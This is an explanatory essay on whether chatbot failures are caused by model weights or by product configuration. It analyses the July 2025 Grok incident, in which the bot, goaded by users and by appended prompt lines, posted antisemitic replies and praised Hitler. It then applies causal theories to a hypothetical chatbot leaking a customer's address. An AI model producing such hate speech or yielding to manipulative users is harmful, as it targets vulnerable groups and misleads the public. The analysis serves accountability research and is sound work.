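# Joint causation of AI failures and the division between model and product

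## What does it mean to say that the model failed, or that the product failed?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a trained model and the software and instructions that a company puts around it. When the chatbot does harm or embarrasses its maker, journalists, regulators and the maker itself tend to ask which of the two went wrong. Often the failure needed both, and a different model or different instructions would have prevented it. Philosophers and lawyers have long dealt with outcomes that have several causes, none of them enough alone. They disagree about whether it makes sense to single out one cause, and on some accounts of causation the division between model failures and product failures looks incoherent.

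### Weights and configuration

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, until it answers in ways its developer prefers. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. They define a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

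*Configuration* is everything that the deployer, the company running the service, sets up around the model's weights. Its best-known part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer puts before the user's message. Configuration also includes retrieved text, sampling settings, filters, the serving code, and tools such as web search. The *product* is the weights and the configuration running together, which is what users interact with.

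When a user sends a message, u, the serving code wraps it in a longer text, which may contain the system prompt, earlier posts in the thread and search results. The weights turn that text into probabilities for the next token, and the sampling settings determine how the software chooses a token. At temperature zero it takes the most likely one, and at higher temperatures it picks one at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A filter may then block the reply. If θ stands for the weights and c for the configuration, the reply y is a draw from a probability distribution P(y | θ, c, u).

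Producing an output y requires both the weights θ and the configuration c. A system prompt can't produce output without weights, and weights need input text and code to run them. A programmer who sends requests directly to the model through its API (the interface that other software uses) and leaves the system prompt blank has still chosen a configuration, though a minimal one. Every test of a model therefore tests it under some configuration, so nobody ever observes a failure caused by the weights alone.

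The model and the product can each make a large difference to the output. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API. On the web, under the same model name, it averaged 5.5, with thirteen of fifteen runs returning 0 and the other two returning 40 and 42. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, gave 15 through its API. The score therefore varied with both the interface and the model. However, the two Grok interfaces may not have been running the same model, because Scarso and colleagues count routing to different checkpoints (saved sets of weights) among the things a deployer can vary out of users' sight. One model name may therefore cover more than one set of weights.

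A *joint failure* is one that would not have happened with different weights, and would also not have happened with a different configuration. This definition is informative only if the alternatives are realistic, such as a rival company's model under the same prompt, or last week's prompt with the same model. Otherwise every failure would trivially count as joint, because random weights produce gibberish under any prompt and a server that is switched off produces no failures at all.

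### The Grok incident of 8 July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X. People can talk to Grok in a private tab, or tag @grok in a post on X and receive a public reply. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved @grok "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that holiday weekend xAI changed the published system prompt, instructing Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changing a system prompt can alter an AI's behaviour without a full update.

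At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a different change, which was not visible from outside. It updated code that prepares text for the @grok bot before the text reaches the model. xAI later said that the update had unintentionally caused the software to append deprecated instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI shut down @grok on X on the afternoon of 8 July.

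Much of what Grok posted in those hours came from one thread. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently set up to provoke, had described children who died in the Texas floods as "future fascists". Grok replied with an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler, and when another asked why, it wrote approvingly of rounding people up and of camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users got it to write violent rape narratives. But Engadget, in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), noted that some of the Nazi references came without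 any prompting. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission.

The official explanations over the next four days differed. In its first statement, on 8 July, Grok's account said the company could "update the model", according to the text in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Compliance is a standing trait that comes chiefly from training, so he was describing the model. But he also blamed "a system prompt regression", which is a problem with the configuration, as PC Gamer reported in *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*.

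In its full account on 12 July, xAI wrote that the root cause was the update to the upstream code, which was "independent of the underlying language model" that powers @grok, and that no other service relying on its Grok models was affected. On the same day, Musk posted that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduced his remark alongside the apology. Musk was complaining about the general difficulty of steering Grok between "woke" answers and MechaHitler, so his remark attributes part of that difficulty to the weights but is not strictly a rival explanation of the 16 hours.

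xAI ran ablations to find out which of the appended instructions mattered. In an ablation, developers remove one part of a system and run it again to see what changes. xAI singled out three lines. One described Grok as telling it like it is and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of the post and to "reflect that in your response". The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained. According to xAI's analysis, which Engadget quoted at length, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

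Because ablations like these vary the instructions while the weights stay the same, they can rank one line of the instructions against another but cannot measure what the weights contributed. The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is true in the sense that, on xAI's account, what changed on the night of 7 July was code. The ablations do not support the phrase if it means that the weights played no part in the posts.

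### A sound model misdirected, or a compliant model exposed

xAI's account is that a sound model received bad instructions. The timing fits this account, and so does the behavior of the other services. In *No, Grok, No*, a long commentary written at the time of the incident, thezvi relayed reports that the private Grok was behaving normally while the public one was not. xAI also reported that, after it deleted the appended instructions, the problem no longer appeared when it reran simulations of the threads that had triggered it. There is also an argument in principle for blaming the instructions. Deployers want a model that adopts the tone they ask for. If someone instructs it to match the tone of a thread full of Nazis, the reply is what the instruction called for, and the mistake lies with whoever let the instruction through.

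The other reading takes Musk's word "compliant" seriously. On this reading, training had already left the model disposed to go along with extremist users, and the deprecated lines exposed that disposition. None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. In May 2025, by contrast, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. According to Czopek, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that directed a specific response on a political topic. The prompt supplied the subject in that case, whereas in July it supplied only a manner of responding, so the content had to come from the users' posts and from what the model had learned in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because the models behind chatbots are first trained on unfiltered online data.

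thezvi went further and declared himself very confident that the "politically incorrect" line would have done nothing like this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If so, other weights would have withstood the same prompt. But he was judging from experience, without a test, and he was writing before xAI disclosed the deprecated instructions, so his judgement concerns the milder line from the published prompt. The experiment that would bear on the question is easy to describe: give several companies' models the whole appended set, along with the same threads, and count the extremist replies.

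Grok also did not comply in every direction. The New York Times put the same questions to successive versions, and The Decoder reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them, while Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A model can follow one instruction but not another, so "too compliant" is a rather coarse diagnosis. Outsiders could not refine it much because, although xAI had published its system prompts, it had disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods, as The Decoder pointed out in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

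People who hold either reading can agree on nearly all of these facts. Someone who thinks the model was sound can grant that a less compliant model would have refused, and someone who thinks it was too compliant can grant that the incident would not have happened without the code update. They disagree about how much bad instruction a sound model ought to withstand. xAI's own wording is awkward for the company, because if three lines of prompt could steer Grok to ignore its core values, those values constrained it only weakly. The company's phrase for what went wrong, "the @grok functionality", also leaves open whether the values were supposed to reside in the weights or in the rest of the prompt.

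### One event, a general tendency, and blame

Musk and xAI seem to conflict partly because they were explaining different things. Philosophers distinguish claims about the cause of one event ("her smoking caused her cancer") from claims about a general causal tendency ("smoking causes cancer"). xAI's statement of 12 July is about one episode with a start time, while Musk's phrase "too compliant" describes how Grok tends to respond, which philosophers would call a disposition. Both can be true. A model can also be far too compliant the whole time it is in use without ever receiving an instruction that reveals it.

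Evidence that a factor tends to cause an outcome does not automatically show that it caused a particular instance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 replies in heated threads is extremist without the three lines, and 50 in 10,000 are with them. The lines then plainly tend to cause extremist replies. Under the but-for test, a factor caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. That test has no certain answer for a single extremist reply from the 16 hours. The lines very probably made the difference, because about 49 in every 50 such replies would not have occurred without them. But any given reply could be the one in 50 that would have occurred anyway, and its wording would not show whether it was.

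A factor is causally relevant if it makes a difference to the outcome, but blame also requires someone who should have acted otherwise. The Texas floods were causally relevant to the worst of Grok's posts, since the thread would not have existed without them, but no one blames the floods. It is harder to judge the users. Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, told the Washington Post in *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the bigger question might be whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. The users' messages are part of neither the weights nor the configuration. They can be causally relevant, and their senders can be blameworthy, whatever one concludes about the weights and the configuration.

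Only the people who make and use weights and prompts can deserve blame for a failure. In July 2025 xAI had trained the model, written the prompt and run the code, so attributing the failure to the model or the product did not shift blame from one company to another. It does when a business builds its service on a model rented from another company. The distinction still mattered to xAI commercially, because it launched Grok 4 on 9 July and offers its models to outside developers, who had less to worry about if the fault lay in code that only @grok used. This commercial interest is a reason to read the statement of 12 July closely, but it is not evidence that the statement was false.

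### Three versions of the incoherence claim

The claim that dividing model failures from product failures is incoherent can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The most radical version is that there is no distinction between the two. Every output comes from weights and configuration together, so every failure is a failure of the pair, and "the model failed" adds nothing to "the product failed". Defenders of this version can also point out that the boundary moves. A developer can train a model to behave as its system prompt used to make it behave, then delete the prompt. Users see the same behavior, but its source has moved from the configuration to the weights. Someone could answer this version by showing that weights and configuration have separately identifiable effects, even if neither ever acts alone.

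A more moderate version accepts the distinction but denies that "was it the model?" has a single answer until the speaker states a contrast, the alternative against which the question is asked. On this view the question is reasonable but incomplete, like "is Lyon far?" asked without a starting point. If we ask why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July rather than carrying on as it had the week before, the answer is the code update. If we ask why Grok did so when another company's model with the same instructions might have refused, the answer is the weights, provided thezvi's hunch is right and extends to the full set of instructions.

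According to the remaining version, someone who says "the model failed" reports no causal fact beyond those that everyone already accepts, and only expresses a judgement about who should pay, apologise or change their ways. Two engineers could then agree on every ablation, log and rate of extremist replies and still disagree about whether the model failed, and no further experiment could resolve their disagreement.

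## Do the but-for and INUS tests single out the model or the configuration?

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a stranger a customer's home address. The shop's software had put the customer's record into the prompt. Without that record, the model could not have revealed the address, which never appeared in its training data. The leak is a joint failure because the model's weights also contributed to it. They dispose the model to share whatever its prompt contains with anyone who asks, and a rival company's model would have refused the stranger under the same prompt.

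Most courts would begin with the but-for test, which Fumerton and Kress, in *Causation and the Law* (2001), call the traditional test of causation in tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs). The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

The stranger would get a refusal if the rival's weights were used, and an apology or perhaps an invented address if the prompt left out the record. The weights and the configuration therefore both pass the test, and because a factor can only pass or fail, the test doesn't rank one above the other. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) likewise counts both lightning and an arsonist's dropped match as causes of a forest fire when the forest burns down only if both occur.

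This result follows from the definition of a joint failure. The test is more useful earlier, when an engineer has found a leak but does not yet know whether it was a joint failure. Many other factors also pass the test, including the stranger's question, the lack of a filter on the chatbot's replies, and the customer's decision to open an account.

### When a second cause stands ready

Suppose the address also appeared in a stolen list that the model memorised in training, and the prompt orders the chatbot to read out the record on request, an order that the rival's model would also obey. The address would still leak from the record if the rival's weights were used, and from the model's memory if the record were removed from the prompt. Neither the weights nor the configuration passes the but-for test, because either alone would have sufficed to cause the leak. This is called *overdetermination*.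 An engineer who swaps one factor at a time would see the leak in both runs and may wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered, even though changing both would stop it.

In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, neither is. The verdict changes even though the companies do the same thing in all three cases. Likewise, whether the weights and the configuration pass the but-for test depends on how much it takes to produce the failure, not only on what each contributed.

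The but-for test also gives the wrong answer under *preemption*, where one factor acts before the other can. Suppose the shop's software sends each question to both the model and a table of stock replies, then shows whichever answer is ready first. The table contains the address by mistake, and its reply reaches the stranger at once. Two seconds later the model finishes a reply with the same address, which the software discards. The stock reply caused the leak, not the weights, but it fails the but-for test because without it the stranger would have read the address two seconds later. In the literature's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first.

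Lewis's own repair was to look for a chain of events where each depends on the one before. This works if the software calls the model only when the table has no answer. Once the software has found a stock reply, the model will never run, so the leak depends on the finding and the finding depends on the table. But when both processes run and one arrives late, the leak doesn't depend on any earlier step in this way. Counting the later leak as a different leak would restore the dependence, but Lewis resisted this because it multiplies causes. If a full stomach slows a poison, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, then the victim's dinner becomes a cause of the death. In the same way, a busy server that delayed the stock reply by a tenth of a second would become a cause of the leak.

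### Mackie's short circuit

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined a house fire that experts attribute to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler overhead. But the short circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result.

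In Mackie's formula, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions A needs to produce P, and Y for all the other ways P can come about. Someone who says that A caused P usually also implies that A and X were present and that none of the other ways occurred.

The original leak fits this form. Let W be the weights' disposition to share what the prompt contains, C the record in the prompt, U the stranger's question, and B a filter that would have blocked the reply. The address gets out if and only if

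(W and C and U and not-B) or Y,

where Y covers everything else, such as an employee who emails the address or a thief who copies the database. To show that W is an INUS condition, put W in the place of A and let X be "C and U and not-B". W is not sufficient alone, because the weights do not contain the address. X is not sufficient alone, because the rival's model would have refused. To show the same for C, exchange the letters W and C. The formula has no special place for either of them, and the question and the missing filter qualify by the same steps.

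Jaegwon Kim objected that the INUS analysis fits general causal claims better than claims about one event, because it is hard to see how a single event could have "other ways" of coming about (reported in *INUS Analysis of Causation*, a 2004 University of Idaho course handout). The objection has less force for software than for house fires, because engineers can run the same weights and prompt again and check whether conditions of that kind regularly produce a leak.

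Mackie's account handles preemption better than the but-for test. In 1965 he counted Smith and Jones's actions as a cause of a crime they committed, even though their boss would have sent others if they had not done it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, reports that Mackie took the opposite view in a 1974 book, and argues that he did not need to. On Strevens's reading, we remove a factor from a sufficient condition by leaving it unstated, not by supposing it absent, and then check whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the result. For the stock reply, the relevant conditions are that the table held the address, that its reply was ready first, and that the software showed the first reply. Together these guarantee the leak, but without the table's contents they do not, and the test does not take into account the model that was available as a backup.

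Mackie was less sure about overdetermination. When lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette into the straw, neither event meets his requirements, because the other was also sufficient for the fire. He thought this matched ordinary speech, since people hesitate to call either the cause, and he left readers free to add a rule that counts both.

### What the causal field takes for granted

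Mackie also held that a causal claim is incomplete until someone specifies the range of cases being compared, which he called the *causal field*. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and then the answer may be a dose of radiation. It may also mean "why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?", and then radiation cannot be the answer, because a feature present throughout the field cannot distinguish the cases with the effect from those without it.

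If the field is all the conversations that the shop's chatbot has ever had, with the same weights throughout, then the weights are part of the field and the configuration looks like the only possible cause within the system. xAI used a field of this sort in its account of the Grok incident, which compared the bot before and after a code update. The weights look like the only possible cause if the field is instead every model that the shop could have rented, all under the shop's prompt, because the prompt is then constant.

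Mackie considered it "in general an arbitrary matter" whether a feature is part of the causal field or a possible cause, though it cannot be both at once. Two engineers who name different causes may be assuming different causal fields and have no factual disagreement. But neither can conclude that the factor they held fixed played no part, just as xAI could not from its ablations.

### The NESS test

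The legal scholar Richard Wright adapted Mackie's idea to cover overdetermination. On his NESS test, a factor is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that were actually present. Unlike Mackie's version, the test does not require every other sufficient set to be absent. In the leak that had two sources, one sufficient set contains the weights with the memorised address, the stranger's question, and the absence of any instruction or filter to prevent the leak. Another contains the prompt with its order to read out the record, the question, and the fact that some ordinary, obedient model was running. The weights are necessary to the first set and the prompt to the second, so both are causes.

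The test also works for larger groups. Suppose five people each put one drop of poison in a cup of coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. No single drop passes the but-for test, because four would remain without it. But each drop belongs to a set of three that is enough to kill, and that set would not be enough without it.

Fumerton and Kress found the general idea attractive but argued that it mishandles preemption. If "sufficient" means only that the laws of nature guarantee the outcome once the set is in place, the test gives the wrong result for the stock reply. Three facts were true in that case: the model finished a reply containing the address, the software shows the first reply to be ready, and any reply ready sooner also contained the address. Together they guarantee that the stranger sees the address, and without the fact about the model they do not. The weights behind a discarded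 reply would thus count as a cause of the leak. Wright has indicated sympathy for requiring *causal* sufficiency instead, which would exclude them. But Fumerton and Kress point out that the definition of causation then rests on an unexplained notion of causal sufficiency.

### Actual causes in structural models

Computer scientists have a more exact method, in which they describe a situation by variables and write an equation for each variable that depends on others. An analyst can then intervene, setting one variable by hand, and work out what happens to the rest. For the leak, let W be 1 if the weights are of the leaky kind, C be 1 if the configuration exposes the address, and L be 1 if the address gets out. The joint failure has the equation L = min(W, C), so L is 1 only if W and C are both 1. The overdetermined failure has L = max(W, C).

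Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of an *actual cause*, the cause of a particular event, for such models in 2001, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. On the modified definition, a factor or group of factors is an actual cause of an outcome if three things hold:

- The factors and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the factors would have prevented the outcome, while the analyst holds some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
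- No smaller part of the group would meet the same conditions.

In the joint failure, setting either W or C to 0 makes L equal to 0, so each is an actual cause by itself. In the overdetermined failure, setting W to 0 leaves L at 1 because C is still 1, and holding C at its actual value does not change this. Only changing both prevents the leak, so the weights and the configuration together form one cause and each is *part of a cause*. The original, looser definition let the analyst set C to a value it did not actually have, so it counted each factor as a cause by itself.

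To handle preemption, the analysis needs variables for what the stranger actually saw, which was the stock reply and not the model's. If we hold fixed that the stranger did not see the model's reply and delete the address from the table, there is no leak, so the stock reply is a cause. If we instead change the model's discarded reply, the stranger still reads the stock reply, whatever we hold fixed, so the weights are not a cause. Most people would give the same verdict, and the software's logs can supply the facts needed to reach it.

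The legal and mathematical approaches are closely related. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gave conditions under which a definition modelled on Wright's test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition. Those conditions held in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

The answer still depends on which variables the analyst chooses. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, observes that a causal model with no variable for smoking can never show that smoking caused a cancer. Choosing the variables is therefore much like choosing Mackie's causal field. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, used this approach to explain crashes of a simulated car driven by a neural network. Their candidate causes were the obstacles on the track, and the trained controller stayed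 the same in every run. Such an analysis can identify which obstacles are enough to reproduce a crash, but by design it cannot identify the controller's weights as a cause. Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of variables as a feature, because it shifts the argument to which causal model represents the situation better.

### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions all treat causation as all-or-nothing. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a measure of degree. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0, and a cause has a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. In their example, eleven people vote in an election. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner gets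 all eleven votes, five other people must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

In the joint leak, the outcome already depends on both the weights and the configuration, so k is 0 for each and each has degree 1. In the overdetermined leak, the analyst must remove one source before the outcome depends on the other, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

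| Type of failure | But-for test | NESS test | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (both required) | Both pass | Both pass | Each is a cause | Weights 1, configuration 1 |
| Overdetermined (either enough) | Neither passes | Both pass | The pair is a cause, and each is part of it | Weights 1/2, configuration 1/2 |
| Preempted (stock reply arrives first) | Neither passes | Stock reply passes; weights disputed | Stock reply is the cause | Weights 0, stock reply 1 or 1/2 |

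The last entry depends on whether the analyst may consider a case in which the stock reply is missing and the model's reply still does not appear. If that case is too far-fetched to allow, the stock reply gets 1/2.

The degrees add up to 2 for the joint leak, 1 for the overdetermined leak and 6 for the six-to-five election. They need not sum to 1 because each degree separately measures how close the outcome was to depending on one factor. If the missing filter was also decisive, it too gets degree 1, and the weights and the configuration each keep theirs. The degrees are therefore not percentage shares of a failure, which require a different calculation.

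When an investigator doesn't know which story is true, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility across the stories, weighted by each story's probability, and call the result the degree of blame. If the joint, overdetermined and preempted stories are equally likely, the model's weights get (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2. The configuration gets (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 5/6, if the stock reply counts for 1. "Blame" is a technical term here, since the calculation ignores intentions. Halpern also concedes that the formula is naive, and that a measure that falls faster as k grows may suit some cases better.

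### An audit of AI agents in 2026

Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026) builds this calculus into a system for auditing groups of AI agents. Each agent signs its messages so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. After a failure, the system discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome, to handle preemption. It then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and assigns each agent a degree of responsibility. Finally, it reruns the episode without each alleged cause to check that the risk of failure falls.

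Du and Chen tested it on a team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers under a declared rule, and a verifier. They deliberately introduced faults and expected joint causation to explain very few of the resulting failures. But a solver and the aggregator were joint causes in about 95% of the failures (56 of 57 in one batch, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in the last). A method that names only one cause would have missed another in nearly every case.

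That figure depends partly on the aggregator's duty. Du and Chen count a breach of duty as a cause when compliance would have prevented the failure, and the aggregator's rule would have caught most of the solvers' errors. They also measured each method's error as the distance between its verdict and a reference profile of responsibility. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.170 for Audita. Without the duties, Audita's error rose to 0.408, the same as for a simpler method that changes one factor at a time. The reference profile took duties into account, which favoured the full version of Audita, but another result does not depend on that choice. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of who was culpable flipped in about 70% of cases.

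Audita compares agents with one another, but an auditor could instead treat the weights as one variable and the prompt as another. For a joint failure, the formula would then return 1 for each.

### Random sampling

One might object that none of this applies to chatbots, because Mackie's account and the NESS test both rely on sufficient conditions. With random sampling, the same weights, configuration and message may produce a leak on one run and a refusal on the next, so nothing is strictly sufficient for the leak. Fumerton and Kress raise this objection to the NESS test in general, and Strevens restricts his defence of Mackie to deterministic processes.

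On Lewis's account, a cause need not be sufficient for its effect. He imagined a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that changes the chance of an explosion. Someone turns up the dial and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, so the but-for test gives no clear answer, but turning the dial was surely a cause. Lewis therefore proposed that an event depends causally on a factor if its chance would have been much lower without that factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's chatbot leaks the address in 8% of runs, but would leak it in only 0.1% with the rival's weights and 0.2% without the record in the prompt. If a leak occurs, it depends causally on both the weights and the configuration.

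Describing the situation more fully can also restore sufficiency. Halpern recommends keeping the equations deterministic and putting everything that looks like chance into an extra background variable. Most chatbots actually have such a variable, the seed from which the software generates its random numbers. The weights, configuration, message and seed together fix the reply if the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time. Mackie's formula then applies as before, with the seed as one more conjunct. Du and Chen obtained exact reruns by fixing the seed and running one job at a time on an idle server, because handling several requests at once changes the order of the arithmetic. Where a company rents a model and controls none of this, Du and Chen rerun the episode many times and report a confidence interval for the fall in risk.

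Lewis's definition leaves "much lower" vague. Fixing the seed settles what other weights would have done, but slightly arbitrarily, since the same random numbers may pick quite different words from a different model. Neither problem favours the weights over the configuration, because randomness enters after the two have jointly produced the probabilities, and it weakens the link from each of them to the reply.

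### Relevance without selection

The tests can establish whether a factor was causally relevant, and sometimes they separate the weights from the configuration. In the stock reply case, the product discarded the model's output and leaked the address, so the configuration caused the leak and the weights did not. This is a problem for the most radical version of the incoherence claim, which holds that "the model failed" adds nothing to "the product failed".

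When a failure is joint, the tests don't single out either the model or the configuration. Both count as causes, and better evidence would only show this more firmly. Lewis called his concept of causation "nondiscriminatory" because it does not select among causes. Mackie likewise said that his analysis does not guarantee a unique cause, and he was happy to add the existence of the criminal organisation as a "deeper" cause of Smith and Jones's crime. Picking out one relevant factor as *the* cause takes more than these tests. Fumerton and Kress describe a careless driver who injures a pedestrian crossing against a red light. Both people's conduct was causally relevant, and they suggest that anyone who calls one of them "the cause" is already guided by a view of who was responsible.

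## Why do people still name one factor as the cause?

After the chatbot leaks an address, few people at the shop will explain the leak by listing the weights, the customer record, the stranger's question and the missing filter. Most will say that the new prompt caused it, or that the model did. Philosophers call this habit *causal selection*. Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues quote Lewis on it in *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*. He wrote that we may pick out the abnormal causes, those under human control, those we think good or bad, "or just those we want to talk about", and that he had nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination".

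Experiments since then have shown that people select causes in fairly regular ways. These regularities help explain why an engineer who has just changed a prompt blames the prompt, while someone comparing rival chatbots blames the model. If the selection were arbitrary, an argument over whether the model or the product failed would be an argument about emphasis.

### Abnormal factors and voluntary acts

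The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a more orderly account of how people select a cause in *Causation in the Law* (1959), well before Lewis wrote. English judges often say that they choose among the but-for causes of a harm by common sense, usually without explaining what that means, and Hart and Honoré tried to spell it out. According to Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, they found that ordinary people favour abnormal factors and voluntary acts as causes.

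People tend to name as the cause whatever departs from the usual course of events. They blame a house fire on a short circuit or a lightning strike, not on oxygen, although the house could not have burned without it. What counts as usual depends on the setting. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory that takes precautions to exclude oxygen, people may well name the oxygen. It also depends on custom, so an omission can be a cause if people normally do the thing omitted, such as turning on their headlights when driving at night. By the same reasoning, the shop's missing filter is a better candidate if most shops have one.

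People single out voluntary acts as causes even when anyone could have predicted them. Hart and Honoré held that people trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and tend not to look for earlier causes. If the stranger tricked the chatbot on purpose, many people would name the stranger as the cause before they named the weights or the prompt.

Hart and Honoré also distinguished between explaining a puzzling event and attributing it to someone once we know how it happened, though they thought people use the same principles for both. For example, an engineer reading logs on the night of a leak wants to explain it, while a regulator six months later wants to decide whom to attribute it to.

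Their evidence was their own intuitions about English usage, and critics objected that these were the intuitions of two lawyers. Summers accepts the objection but points out that the critics had no data either. Experimental psychologists have since tested both principles, and he concludes that the principles are well founded but need refinement.

### Pens and wires

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) uses a story about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. The professors take them too, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen.

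Each act was a but-for cause of the problem. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the statement that Professor Smith caused it 5.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8. Smith's act broke a rule, but it was not unusual, since professors took pens all the time.

The same thing happens with machine parts. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is not. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as the cause and the black wire 2.7. This case is closer to a chatbot than the pens are because weights and prompts, like the wires, can depart from what their designers intended but cannot break moral rules.

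Hitchcock and Knobe explain both results by the alternatives people consider. To judge whether something caused an outcome, we imagine what would have happened without it, and we do this more readily for things that are rare or against the rules. We easily imagine the professor leaving the pen alone. Imagining the assistant doing the same takes more effort, so we are less likely to notice that this would also have prevented the problem.

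Clarke and colleagues found that people still favored one factor when the wording did not invite them to name a single culprit, as "caused the problem" does. They asked 587 people whether a driver's conduct was *one of the causes* of a collision in which Rachel had driven through a red light while Greta had a green one. Rachel's conduct averaged 5.96 on the seven-point scale and Greta's 3.30. Some participants first read that the collision had many causes, and some also read that it would not have happened if Greta had acted differently, but neither reminder made a detectable difference. Still, about 38% agreed, at least slightly, that Greta's conduct was one of the causes. So a sizeable minority may use the word "cause" roughly as Lewis did, and a shop owner and a philosopher who disagree about "a cause of the leak" may be using the word differently.

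### A formula for causal strength

Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe turned the idea about alternatives into a measure of causal strength in 2017. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the mental procedure behind it. Someone judging how much a factor F caused an effect E imagines a case in which F is either present or absent, and the more normal F is, the more likely they are to imagine it present.

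If they have imagined F absent, they check whether F was necessary, by asking whether E would then have failed to occur. If they have imagined F present, they check whether F is sufficient, by asking whether E would still occur when the other factors vary as they normally do. They repeat this a few times. The strength of F is the proportion of checks that succeed, which over many repetitions approaches

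P(F absent) × N + P(F present) × S

where N is the probability that a check for necessity succeeds and S is the probability that a check for sufficiency succeeds. P(F present) is the probability of *imagining* F present. It rises with how often F occurs, but a rule against F lowers it, which is how the formula covers Professor Smith.

In a joint failure, removing F always prevents the failure, so N is 1. Putting F in place produces the failure only if the other factor, A, is there too, so S is P(A present). The strength of F is then

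P(F absent) + P(F present) × P(A present).

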